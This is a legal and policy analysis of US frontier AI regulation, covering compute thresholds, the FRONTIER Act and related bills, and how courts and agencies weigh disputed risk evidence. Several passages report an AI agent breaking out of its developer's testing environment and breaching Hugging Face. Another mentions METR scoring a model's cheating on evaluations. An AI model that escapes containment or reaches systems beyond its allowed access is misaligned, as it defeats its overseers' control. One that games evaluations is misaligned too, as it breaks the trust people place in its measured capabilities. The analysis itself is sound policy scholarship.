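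A frontier AI law has to define which models it covers. If it covered "dangerous" models, people would have to argue about risk again every time they applied the law. The general definition in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, had this problem. It covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, for example by substantially lowering the barriers for non-experts to make weapons, so a developer had to judge how dangerous its own model was to know whether the definition applied. For the order's reporting duties, the drafters used an interim test that anyone could check: more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The thousandfold lower threshold implies that the drafters thought biological models could be dangerous at a much smaller scale, but the definition includes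 no estimate of how dangerous.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains why training compute is an appealing way to decide which models a law covers. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and so know early whether the law will apply, and a regulator can verify the figure later. Compute is also hard to manipulate, and it tracks performance more closely than the alternatives, such as the number of parameters or the size of the training dataset.

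Developers' experience supports the link from compute to capability fairly well. The link from capability to danger is weaker, as the novice laboratory trial suggests. Neither link implies a particular threshold. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is a tenth of California's, and no measurements show that danger begins at either. California's 10²⁶ has spread largely by imitation, from the executive order to SB 1047 and SB 53, and then to Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill that died in the state senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that the main federal bill uses it too.

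Compute thresholds also go out of date. If, for example, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and would fall below California's threshold with the same capabilities. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the American and European thresholds equals a little over three years of progress.

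Adding a minimum training cost can widen the gap. The final version of SB 1047 covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million. If 10²⁶ operations cost exactly that in 2024 and prices halved every two years, a developer in 2028 could train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations for $75 million, and the law would not cover it. The May 2024 version had a performance test that could also bring in models trained with less compute, so it was less likely than the final version to miss dangerous models but more likely to burden developers of ordinary ones.

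Drafters have several ways to keep a threshold current. The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who could adjust the threshold. The table compares the bill with other texts.

| Text | Training compute line | Other tests | Who can change the compute line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations | Cost above $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 |
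| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The Commission can add models below the line | The Commission |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 10²⁶ operations, counting later modifications | Heavier duties for developers with large revenues and AI spending | The Under Secretary, who may only raise it |

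The FRONTIER Act oddly lets the Under Secretary raise its compute threshold, while only Congress could lower it. The bill instructs the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances mainly make smaller models more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The power to raise it does solve the opposite problem, when cheap hardware makes 10²⁶ operations commonplace. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, but need only determine whether an increase is warranted.

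Bommasani and colleagues recommend more flexibility than this. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want policymakers to be able to replace the metric as well as its value. Another federal proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), uses no compute figure. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That test identifies companies that can afford to comply, but it is even less closely tied to danger than a compute threshold.

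### Laws that make developers produce the evidence

A legislature that bans an AI model as too dangerous needs some basis for that judgment. To require the developer to test the model and publish the results, it needs only to believe that the danger is worth investigating and that the developer has information the public lacks. That lack of information is much easier to establish than the probability of a catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, report "systemic opacity" in the AI industry on matters such as testing before release and effects after it. Developers may still object that disclosure requirements compel speech, and a court could then ask for more evidence.

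The laws and bills generate different kinds of evidence:

- Risk frameworks show how a developer defines and measures danger. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all require them.
- Incident reports record what has gone wrong. They could eventually supply the reference class that forecasters lack, though only for events that developers notice and report.
- Audits test whether a developer follows its own framework. The FRONTIER Act would require one every year from developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

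The FRONTIER Act goes further for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. It would assess whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

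Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and that estimate can determine whether a model passes assessment under the bill. If a model is worth $2 billion a year to its users and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, an assessor who puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1% would expect $1 billion in harm and pass the model, while one who puts it at 3% would expect $3 billion and fail it. The bill does not specify whose probability to use. An organization that applies for a licence must propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary may license it only after finding that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. Congress would therefore not state a risk estimate itself, but an agency would have to defend its choice of who makes one. The bill also calls for revoking a licence when new technology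 makes an organization's methods obsolete.

The government would need more evidence to act against a single company. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" after making a written finding that states the facts and the main reasons. If the department had published relevant methods, the Secretary would also have to prepare a technical assessment that applies them. The Secretary could act sooner, on a preliminary determination, by issuing a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A federal court could review a final order under the arbitrary-or-capricious test.

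The bill sets no minimum probability even for an imminent catastrophic risk, which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of mass harm. Under a literal reading, the risk must be present or impending, but the harm could be years away. A judge might well read "imminent" more narrowly, but a developer and the Secretary could argue for a long time about which reading Congress intended.

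### The risk claims behind the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft they had released in June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft already contained transparency, incident-reporting and independent verification provisions. None of the FRONTIER Act's nine sections contains findings, so its sponsors' public statements are the best guide to the risk claims behind it.

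In a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan say the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, without saying how likely that risk is. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, calls the situation "a four-alarm fire" and says frontier models could have the power to cause serious harm. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, offers the most concrete evidence. She points out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and reached systems it was never supposed to touch.

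Houchin was evidently referring to the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an agent built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI had disclosed the breach two days earlier. Her claim is stronger than a forecast because the event happened. The breach shows that a developer's containment can fail, which supports requiring developers to report such failures. But one incident can't show how often they occur, and linking a breach of a company's computers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage still requires a risk model.

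The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day, might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. The bill would cover incidents outside structured testing that involve systems companies offer to others. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act fits the breach better because its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a frontier model, with no exception for tests.

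Other members of Congress rely on the opinions of people in the industry. Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence), told the Senate that many of the most knowledgeable people in the world say humans cannot control the technology. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports the best-known estimate of this kind, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who puts the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Such statements carry some weight because executives know their systems well and have little obvious reason to frighten their own customers. But Amodei's figure is a personal judgement about an undefined outcome, and it can't be used to calculate what an audit requirement would achieve. AP also cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans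 thought AI was developing too fast. Like the California survey, the poll is evidence of whether voters want a law, not of how dangerous AI is.

Opponents of state AI laws cite disputed models too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that federal preemption, which would replace state AI laws with one national standard, would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About 94% of that, or $561 billion, is a forecast of extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. A legislator who discounts a safety advocate's estimate because it depends on a chain of assumptions should discount this one as well.

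### Where the bill stood in December 2026

H.R. 9925 had not become law by early December. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. The Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

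On 19 November Trahan released a summary of the new version, but she had not published its text by the end of the month. According to Politico, it would widen the duty to report incidents and make companies disclose recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, and submit it to audits. The new version would therefore make developers document what they are doing, as the July bill would, but in response to a more speculative risk.

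The rewrite would also change who can collect evidence. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the areas that make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The new version would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Several states could then collect incident reports and risk frameworks under different definitions, which would raise developers' costs but let legislators compare what each state collects.

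Lau and colleagues report that a new cross-party group in the US House, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, plans to assess the causes of AI failures by drawing on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. These contacts could brief members faster than a formal investigation could, but outsiders would find it harder to check what they say.

AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them to revive them.

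## Can a court strike down an AI law because its evidence is weak?

A US court can strike down an AI law because its evidence is weak, but generally only if the law burdens a constitutional right such as free speech. The government must then show that the harm is real. If a law regulates only conduct, the legislature may act on a risk it has reasoned about but never measured. Lawyers therefore argue first about which constitutional test applies, and the answer often decides the case.

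### Laws that need only a plausible reason

Under rational-basis review, a judge does not weigh the legislature's evidence. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a federal law required cable television systems to get a local franchise but exempted some systems that served only buildings under common ownership. Operators who served separately owned buildings from one satellite dish argued that the distinction was irrational. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the Supreme Court that a legislative choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". The operators had to rule out every conceivable reason for the distinction, including reasons Congress never considered. The Court itself suggested that systems under common ownership might tend to be small, so regulating them might cost more than it was worth.

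A developer who challenged a compute threshold under this test would have to show that nobody could rationally connect more training compute with more danger. Proving that California's legislators copied the figure of 10²⁶ from an executive order would not help.

Legislatures also have latitude when scientists disagree. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Court upheld a federal ban on one method of abortion although doctors disagreed about whether that method was sometimes the safest for the patient. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that legislatures have "wide discretion" in areas of medical and scientific uncertainty. The Court was applying an abortion test, since overruled, that was stricter than rational basis, so Kennedy also checked Congress's findings. He rejected the findings that no medical school taught the method and that doctors agreed it was never necessary, but the Court still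 upheld the ban because real disagreement was enough to support it.

A legislature that writes "experts agree" into an AI law takes a needless risk. SB 53's finding that "there is concern" avoids that risk.

### When a prediction needs evidence behind it

Intermediate scrutiny applies to many laws that burden speech without targeting its content. The leading cases again involve cable television. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, predicting that many stations would otherwise lose their audiences and decline. The companies sued, and in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) a plurality of the Supreme Court said the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law will relieve them. The plurality accepted that legislators must forecast events without complete data, but it required them to draw reasonable inferences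 from substantial evidence. The record did not show how many stations were in danger, so the Court sent the case back.

The parties spent 18 months gathering tens of thousands of pages of evidence. In the second *Turner* decision (1997), the Court upheld the law by five votes to four. It asked whether Congress's prediction was reasonable and had substantial support, not whether it was right. The majority also considered evidence that the government had gathered after the law passed. A legislature that acts early on an AI risk can therefore fill some of the gaps in its evidence later, perhaps with incident reports that the law produces.

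*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) applied the same test even though nobody had shown that the feared harm had happened. Congress had ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores, because it feared that China would obtain data on some 170 million US users. TikTok replied that China was unlikely to do this. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech but upheld it unanimously. Chinese law obliges ByteDance to assist the state's intelligence work, and China had spent years collecting data about Americans. The justices held that it was reasonable to infer from these facts that China might use TikTok to collect such data, even if it had not done so yet.

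Congress's argument was a risk model without numbers, supported by facts about the attacker's means and motive. Legislators could support a frontier AI law in the same way, by documenting what models can do, who would misuse them and what similar attackers have done before. However, the justices deferred partly because the case involved national security and foreign policy, and they stressed that their holding was narrow. A state legislature could not easily claim the same deference.

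### When the state bears the risk of uncertainty

Strict scrutiny applies when a law singles out speech for its content. The state must have a compelling interest, and its law must be narrowly tailored, which usually means no less restrictive measure would serve that interest as well.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to minors. It admitted that it could not show a direct causal link to harm, but argued that the *Turner* decisions allowed it to make a predictive judgement from competing studies. Justice Antonin Scalia answered that *Turner* had applied a less demanding test, and that here California "bears the risk of uncertainty" and "ambiguous proof will not suffice". He found that nearly all the studies showed only correlation and that the effects were tiny, such as children making louder noises for a few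 minutes after playing. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the studies strong enough and would have left the choice between experts to the legislature.

Better research design would remove only part of this objection. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory assigned people to chatbots at random, so it can provide evidence of cause and effect. But its main result showed no clear benefit from chatbots, and the more favourable estimate came from an exploratory analysis. A legislature could rely on either result under rational-basis review, but under strict scrutiny a judge who followed *Brown* would probably call the trial ambiguous and rule against the state.

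### Which test an AI law triggers

Most duties in an AI safety law, such as testing models, protecting the weights from theft or keeping the ability to shut a system down, regulate business conduct. The Supreme Court has long held that laws regulating conduct may burden speech incidentally, so these duties usually need only a rational basis. Bans on publishing model weights are harder to classify because the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and a developer could argue that weights are similar.

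Rules about what an AI system may produce are also contested. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. AI companies argue that it is. xAI sued Colorado over the state's algorithmic-discrimination act, claiming that the state was forcing it to change the expression of its Grok chatbot to fit an official view of fairness.

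Two rulings on children and social media show how much depends on this first step. In September 2024, in *NetChoice v. Reyes*, a federal judge preliminarily blocked a Utah law that restricted features such as autoplay on minors' accounts. He applied strict scrutiny and found that the state had not offered evidence of a clear causal link between minors' use of social media and poor mental health. His reasoning closely follows *Brown*.

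California fared better in August 2026. Its legislature had restricted algorithmic feeds for minors on similar evidence, including a Surgeon General's report on sleep, depression and self-harm. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) refused to block the rules because Meta, TikTok and Google had not shown that their feeds express anything. The judge compared the feeds, which predict what will hold a user's attention, to a mirror of the user's own interests. The government has to justify a restriction only after a challenger plausibly claims that the law burdens its speech, so the judge did not decide the motions on the strength of the Surgeon General's evidence.

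An AI company has a better claim to be speaking than a social media company does, because a chatbot composes sentences while a feed sorts other people's posts. But nobody at the AI company chooses each sentence. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in an earlier social media case, suggesting that AI tools could weaken the link between human judgement and the result.

### Making companies state facts

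The disclosure duties in recent AI laws compel companies to speak, and courts review such requirements under one of three tests. The most lenient comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. A state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Even under this test, the state needs some evidence. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected a notice that California required of unlicensed pregnancy centres, partly because the state's justification was "purely hypothetical".

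Courts apply the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980) to other rules about commercial speech. The state must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. In 1993 the Court applied that test to strike down a Florida ban on accountants approaching clients in person, because the state had offered no studies or anecdotes. Two years later it upheld a Florida limit on lawyers writing to accident victims, which the state bar supported with a 106-page summary of a two-year study. If the compelled statement isn't commercial speech, strict scrutiny normally applies.

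*X.AI v. Bonta* is the first major test of these rules on an AI disclosure law. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case proceeds.

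The extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) give Bernal's reasons. He classed the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. A buyer might want to know, for example, whether a developer trained its model on medical data. He was tempted to use the *Zauderer* test but applied *Central Hudson*, since the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. (Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) reports that he applied *Zauderer*, but the extracts contradict this.) He thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries.

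Bernal did not find that California had proved its case. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, because further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use or that the state could achieve transparency with a lighter rule. But to get an injunction, xAI had to show that it would probably succeed, so the gaps in the record counted against it. Its claim that the law exposes trade secrets had the same problem. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), Bernal complained of "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. At trial, California will have to produce its own evidence.

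xAI told the Ninth Circuit in May that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California replied in July that AB 2013 concerns "classic commercial speech". Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November and seemed sceptical of xAI, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes.

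### What the climate ruling means for risk reports

The climate decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, came nine days before the judges heard xAI's appeal. The decision helps California on training data but threatens laws that require companies to publish their views about risk. Business groups had challenged two California statutes. SB 253 makes large companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 makes them publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. A trial judge had refused to block either law. On 9 November 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel applied different tests to different parts of the laws.

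The Ninth Circuit panel treated reports of emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy as commercial speech because they contain facts that investors use. Under intermediate scrutiny, the judges credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting of this kind, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). They rejected another of the state's justifications, that the reports would counter misleading environmental claims. The record did not show that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

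The judges applied strict scrutiny to the requirement that companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, because those emissions come from other people's conduct. Companies would have had to estimate many of them from industry averages and proxy data, and the judges thought the estimates too inaccurate to justify the requirement. California had also submitted no evidence that such reporting reduces emissions.

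The panel also ruled against the climate-risk reports, holding that they make companies predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and give value-laden opinions on a politically contested subject. According to Mondaq's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026), California had argued that a company can disclose a risk without endorsing any policy. One judge had asked how a company could discuss its strategy and run scenarios without making judgements about climate risk.

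Under this reasoning, expert disagreement hurts a state in two ways. The more experts dispute a risk model, the more a duty to publish one looks like a duty to take sides, which leads a court to apply strict scrutiny. The state must then meet a heavier burden with disputed evidence. In *Gonzales*, by contrast, disagreement had protected the legislature.

The decision is preliminary and binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit's western states. The dissenting judge, Mark Bennett, would have blocked SB 253 entirely. He argued that emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors find them useful (National Law Review, *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, 2026). If a higher court agreed with him, even purely factual AI disclosures could face strict scrutiny.

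### The federal challenge to state AI laws

The federal government has its own campaign against state AI laws, largely on grounds unrelated to evidence. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force. Attorney General Pam Bondi set it up on 9 January 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, her memo lists three grounds for suing: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override it, or that it is otherwise illegal. (A separate Justice Department group, which Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes, coordinates enforcement against people who misuse AI.)

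The argument that federal regulations override a state's AI law depends on whether the rules conflict, so proving that the AI risk is real would not help the state. The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force has no broad federal AI statute to rely on, and an executive order can lead to a lawsuit but doesn't override state law. *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (Mondaq, 2026) contrasts AI with airlines, where Congress expressly barred states from regulating prices and routes.

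Evidence of harm could matter a little under the Commerce Clause. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a state law that treats local and outside companies alike can still fail if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its supposed local benefits. xAI made this argument against Colorado. An opponent could argue that an AI safety law's benefits are too speculative to outweigh the cost of compliance. This argument would probably be hard to win, since the Supreme Court rejected a similar attack on California's pork rules in 2023, and several justices doubted that judges can weigh economic costs against health and moral benefits at all.

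The task force's best-known case used a different ground. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, claiming that the state's act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) explains that the act required care against differential outcomes between groups but exempted AI used to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. Under equal-protection law, a government that classifies people by race as a remedy needs strong evidence of the discrimination it is correcting. If Colorado had kept the act, it might have had to prove past discrimination, which is a different question from how often AI systems discriminate now.

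In August, the department also sided with xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). The harm from such images is far less speculative than an AI catastrophe, so strong evidence of harm evidently doesn't protect a state law from federal opposition.

### One imagined law under each test

Suppose a state required every developer above a compute threshold to estimate the probability that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, and to publish that estimate and its assumptions before releasing the model. SB 53 comes fairly close, since it requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

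The law would easily survive rational-basis review, because a legislator could suppose that a company will take more care if it has to write down its estimate. Disagreement among forecasters wouldn't matter, however wide. But the law makes companies publish something, so a court would probably apply a stricter test.

The state would next ask the court to apply *Zauderer*, which covers disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". A probability of mass death would be hard to describe that way, because it is a judgement on which experts disagree. A duty to publish test scores or past incidents would fit the standard much better.

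For *Central Hudson* to apply, the state would have to persuade the court that the estimate is commercial speech because customers, insurers and investors rely on it. *TikTok* suggests that the state may then rely on a predicted harm if facts support each step of the prediction. The state would find it harder to show that publishing the estimate helps. California had studies of emissions reporting, but frontier AI laws are probably too new to have produced comparable evidence. The state could cite the secrecy that the California Report found in the industry, though this is stronger evidence for an interest in informing buyers than for a claim that publication prevents deaths.

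In the Ninth Circuit the law would most likely face strict scrutiny. Besides *Sanchez*, a second precedent involves California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which required online companies to write assessments of the risks their products pose to children. In 2023 a trial judge found that the state had not shown that the assessments would address the harm, because its expert blamed the harm on product design while the assessments covered how companies manage data. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2024 that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. It applied strict scrutiny because the requirement made companies give opinions about harmful content.

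A developer challenging the imagined law could name less restrictive options. The state could encourage voluntary reports, test the models itself or regulate dangerous conduct directly, as the *Sanchez* judges suggested California do with emissions. The disclosure laws that governors preferred to limits on releases are therefore more open to a free-speech challenge.

A drafter could reduce that exposure by requiring developers to run specified tests and publish the scores. Running tests is conduct, and the scores are facts about the developers' own products. The state or outside researchers could then use the scores as inputs to a risk model and make the estimate themselves.

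## What must a US agency disclose and explain when it relies on a disputed model?

A federal agency that bases a rule on a disputed model must normally publish the model, let critics respond and answer their serious points. However, Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from these duties, and the Commerce Department has issued its main binding rules on advanced AI as export controls. So far, the department has therefore had little legal obligation to explain its assessments of AI risk.

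### Authority, and the statute's own evidence standard

An agency has only the powers Congress gave it, so it starts with the statute. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges have interpreted statutes without deferring to the agency's reading. A good risk model cannot supply missing authority. If a statute lets an agency regulate chip shipments, proof that rented computing power is dangerous doesn't by itself let the agency regulate rentals.

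Some statutes also set a standard for evidence. The Toxic Substances Control Act, as amended in 2016, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to use science in a way consistent with the "best available science". The EPA must consider whether a model suits its intended use, how clearly its makers documented the assumptions, how well they described the uncertainty, and whether independent experts verified or reviewed it. Most AI risk models would do badly on independent verification and review.

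"Best available" is a comparative standard. In *Southwest Center for Biological Diversity v. Babbitt* (2000), environmental groups wanted the Interior Department to protect a goshawk, and a trial judge ordered the department to count the birds. The D.C. Circuit reversed because the Endangered Species Act requires the department to use the best data available but does not require it to find better data. Under a similar AI statute, an agency could rely on the trial of novices in a biology laboratory despite its small number of successes, but it could not ignore a better trial that someone else had already published.

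Congress has not set a standard of this kind for AI risk in general. The closest thing is the list of considerations in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that Commerce must weigh when deciding which "emerging" technologies to put under export controls. The US chipmakers' trade association summarised them in comments to the department (SIA 2019): whether a technology is essential to national security, whether foreigners can get it elsewhere, whether a control would work, and how it would affect American research. Three of the four concern the effects of the control, and the statute sets no minimum likelihood of harm.

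### Showing the public the model

Under section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must publish notice of a proposed rule, give the public a chance to comment, and include a concise statement of basis and purpose in the rule it adopts. The section does not mention data or models, but the D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal rules, has interpreted it to require agencies to disclose the data and models they rely on.

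*Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) concerned EPA limits on dust from new cement plants, which were based on tests at existing ones. The agency released the test details only after adopting the limits, and manufacturers then found what they considered serious errors. The court sent the limits back to the EPA, holding that an agency may not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, is "known only to the agency".

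*Owner-Operator Independent Drivers v. FMCSA* (2007) applied the same principle to a risk model. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration had raised the daily driving limit for truckers from 10 hours to 11 and let them restart their weekly count after 34 hours off. It justified both changes with a model of how crash risk rises with driving time. The agency had changed its method since an earlier version of the rule but revealed the new one only when it published the final rule. Public Citizen, a consumer group, showed the court specific criticisms it would have made if the agency had disclosed the method earlier. The court struck down both provisions, partly because the agency had also failed to explain critical parts of the model.

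An agency that relies on a study must disclose the unfavourable parts as well as the favourable ones. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had allowed companies to send internet service over power lines, which amateur radio operators feared would drown out their signals. The FCC relied on studies by its own staff but released them with passages blacked out. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the D.C. Circuit ordered it to disclose those passages for comment. The court also sent back the rate at which the FCC assumed interference fades with distance, because the agency had not adequately explained why it rejected newer evidence for a different rate.

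An agency that used Murray and colleagues' ransomware model would probably have to publish more than the final loss figures. Critics would need the estimate of 10 criminal crews, the probability at each stage of an attack, the experts' answers and the method of combining them. If the agency used the simulated experts, critics would also need to know which language model simulated them and what instructions it was given.

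Someone challenging an agency's failure to disclose usually has to show that the missing material mattered, as Public Citizen did. In *Solite v. EPA* (1991), the D.C. Circuit let an agency add data after the comment period if the data merely expanded on and confirmed what it had already published. New test results for a newer AI system might qualify, but a switch to a different risk model would not. The disclosure doctrine could also be vulnerable in the Supreme Court. In *American Radio*, Brett Kavanaugh, then a circuit judge, wrote separately that it has no basis in the text of the Act, and the Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that judges may not invent extra procedures for agencies.

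### Answering the critics

An agency must consider and respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers* (2015). The D.C. Circuit treats a comment as significant if it raises a point that, if true, would require a change in the rule. A comment saying only that experts disagree about AI risk would not meet that test. A comment would probably meet it by arguing that the agency multiplied together the uplift from AI on several laboratory tasks in a trial, when a model fitted to the same trial gave a much smaller combined effect. The agency could keep its figure if it explained why.

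Coglianese's *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* uses a tighter ozone limit to show what the finished explanation should contain. Officials would have to review the health evidence, compare alternative limits, including the existing one, and give reasons for their choice. Coglianese is writing about officials who might take their answer from a chatbot, and he quotes an older decision holding that responsibility for policy must remain "with the agency rather than the computer". The same principle covers a simulation of AI risk, since officials must still decide which experts to trust when a computer multiplies the experts' probabilities.

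Courts usually refuse to consider an objection that nobody raised with the agency. If a researcher finds a flaw in an AI risk model and describes it only in a journal, not in a comment to the agency, a later challenger may be unable to raise it in court.

### The executive branch's own rules

Agencies must also follow rules about scientific quality that outsiders mostly cannot enforce. The oldest is the Information Quality Act, a short provision in a 2000 spending law. It told the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write guidelines on the quality of information that agencies publish, and told agencies to let affected people request corrections. Under the guidelines, which OMB issued in 2002, an agency must disclose enough about the data and methods behind "influential" information for a qualified outsider to reproduce the results. If trade secrets or privacy prevent this,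 as they often would with AI companies' confidential tests, the agency must do especially rigorous checks of its own.

Suppose Commerce published a claim that a company's model can work unaided for 71 hours, the middle of METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company could request a correction, arguing that the number depends on how METR scored cheating. If Commerce refused, the company could appeal within the department, but a court would probably not review the refusal. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), an industry group wanted the data behind official advice that eating less salt lowers blood pressure. The Fourth Circuit held that the Information Quality Act gives no one a legal right to information or to its correctness.

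OMB's 2004 bulletin on peer review requires agencies to have independent specialists review influential scientific information before publishing it. Stricter requirements apply to an assessment that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or that is novel, controversial or precedent-setting. For such an assessment, the agency must publish the reviewers' report and its own written response. An official estimate of catastrophic AI risk would almost certainly count as controversial. But an agency may skip peer review on national security or foreign affairs matters if review would interfere with the need for secrecy or speed. The bulletin also creates no rights that a court can enforce.

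President Trump's Executive Order 14303, "Restoring Gold Standard Science" (23 May 2025), goes further than the court decisions on some points. Unless the law prohibits it, agencies must publish the models behind influential scientific information, including their source code. Staff must also document uncertainty and how it spreads through a model. The ransomware model would meet this uncertainty requirement fairly well because its makers reported a wide range of possible losses, but an official who quoted only the mean would not.

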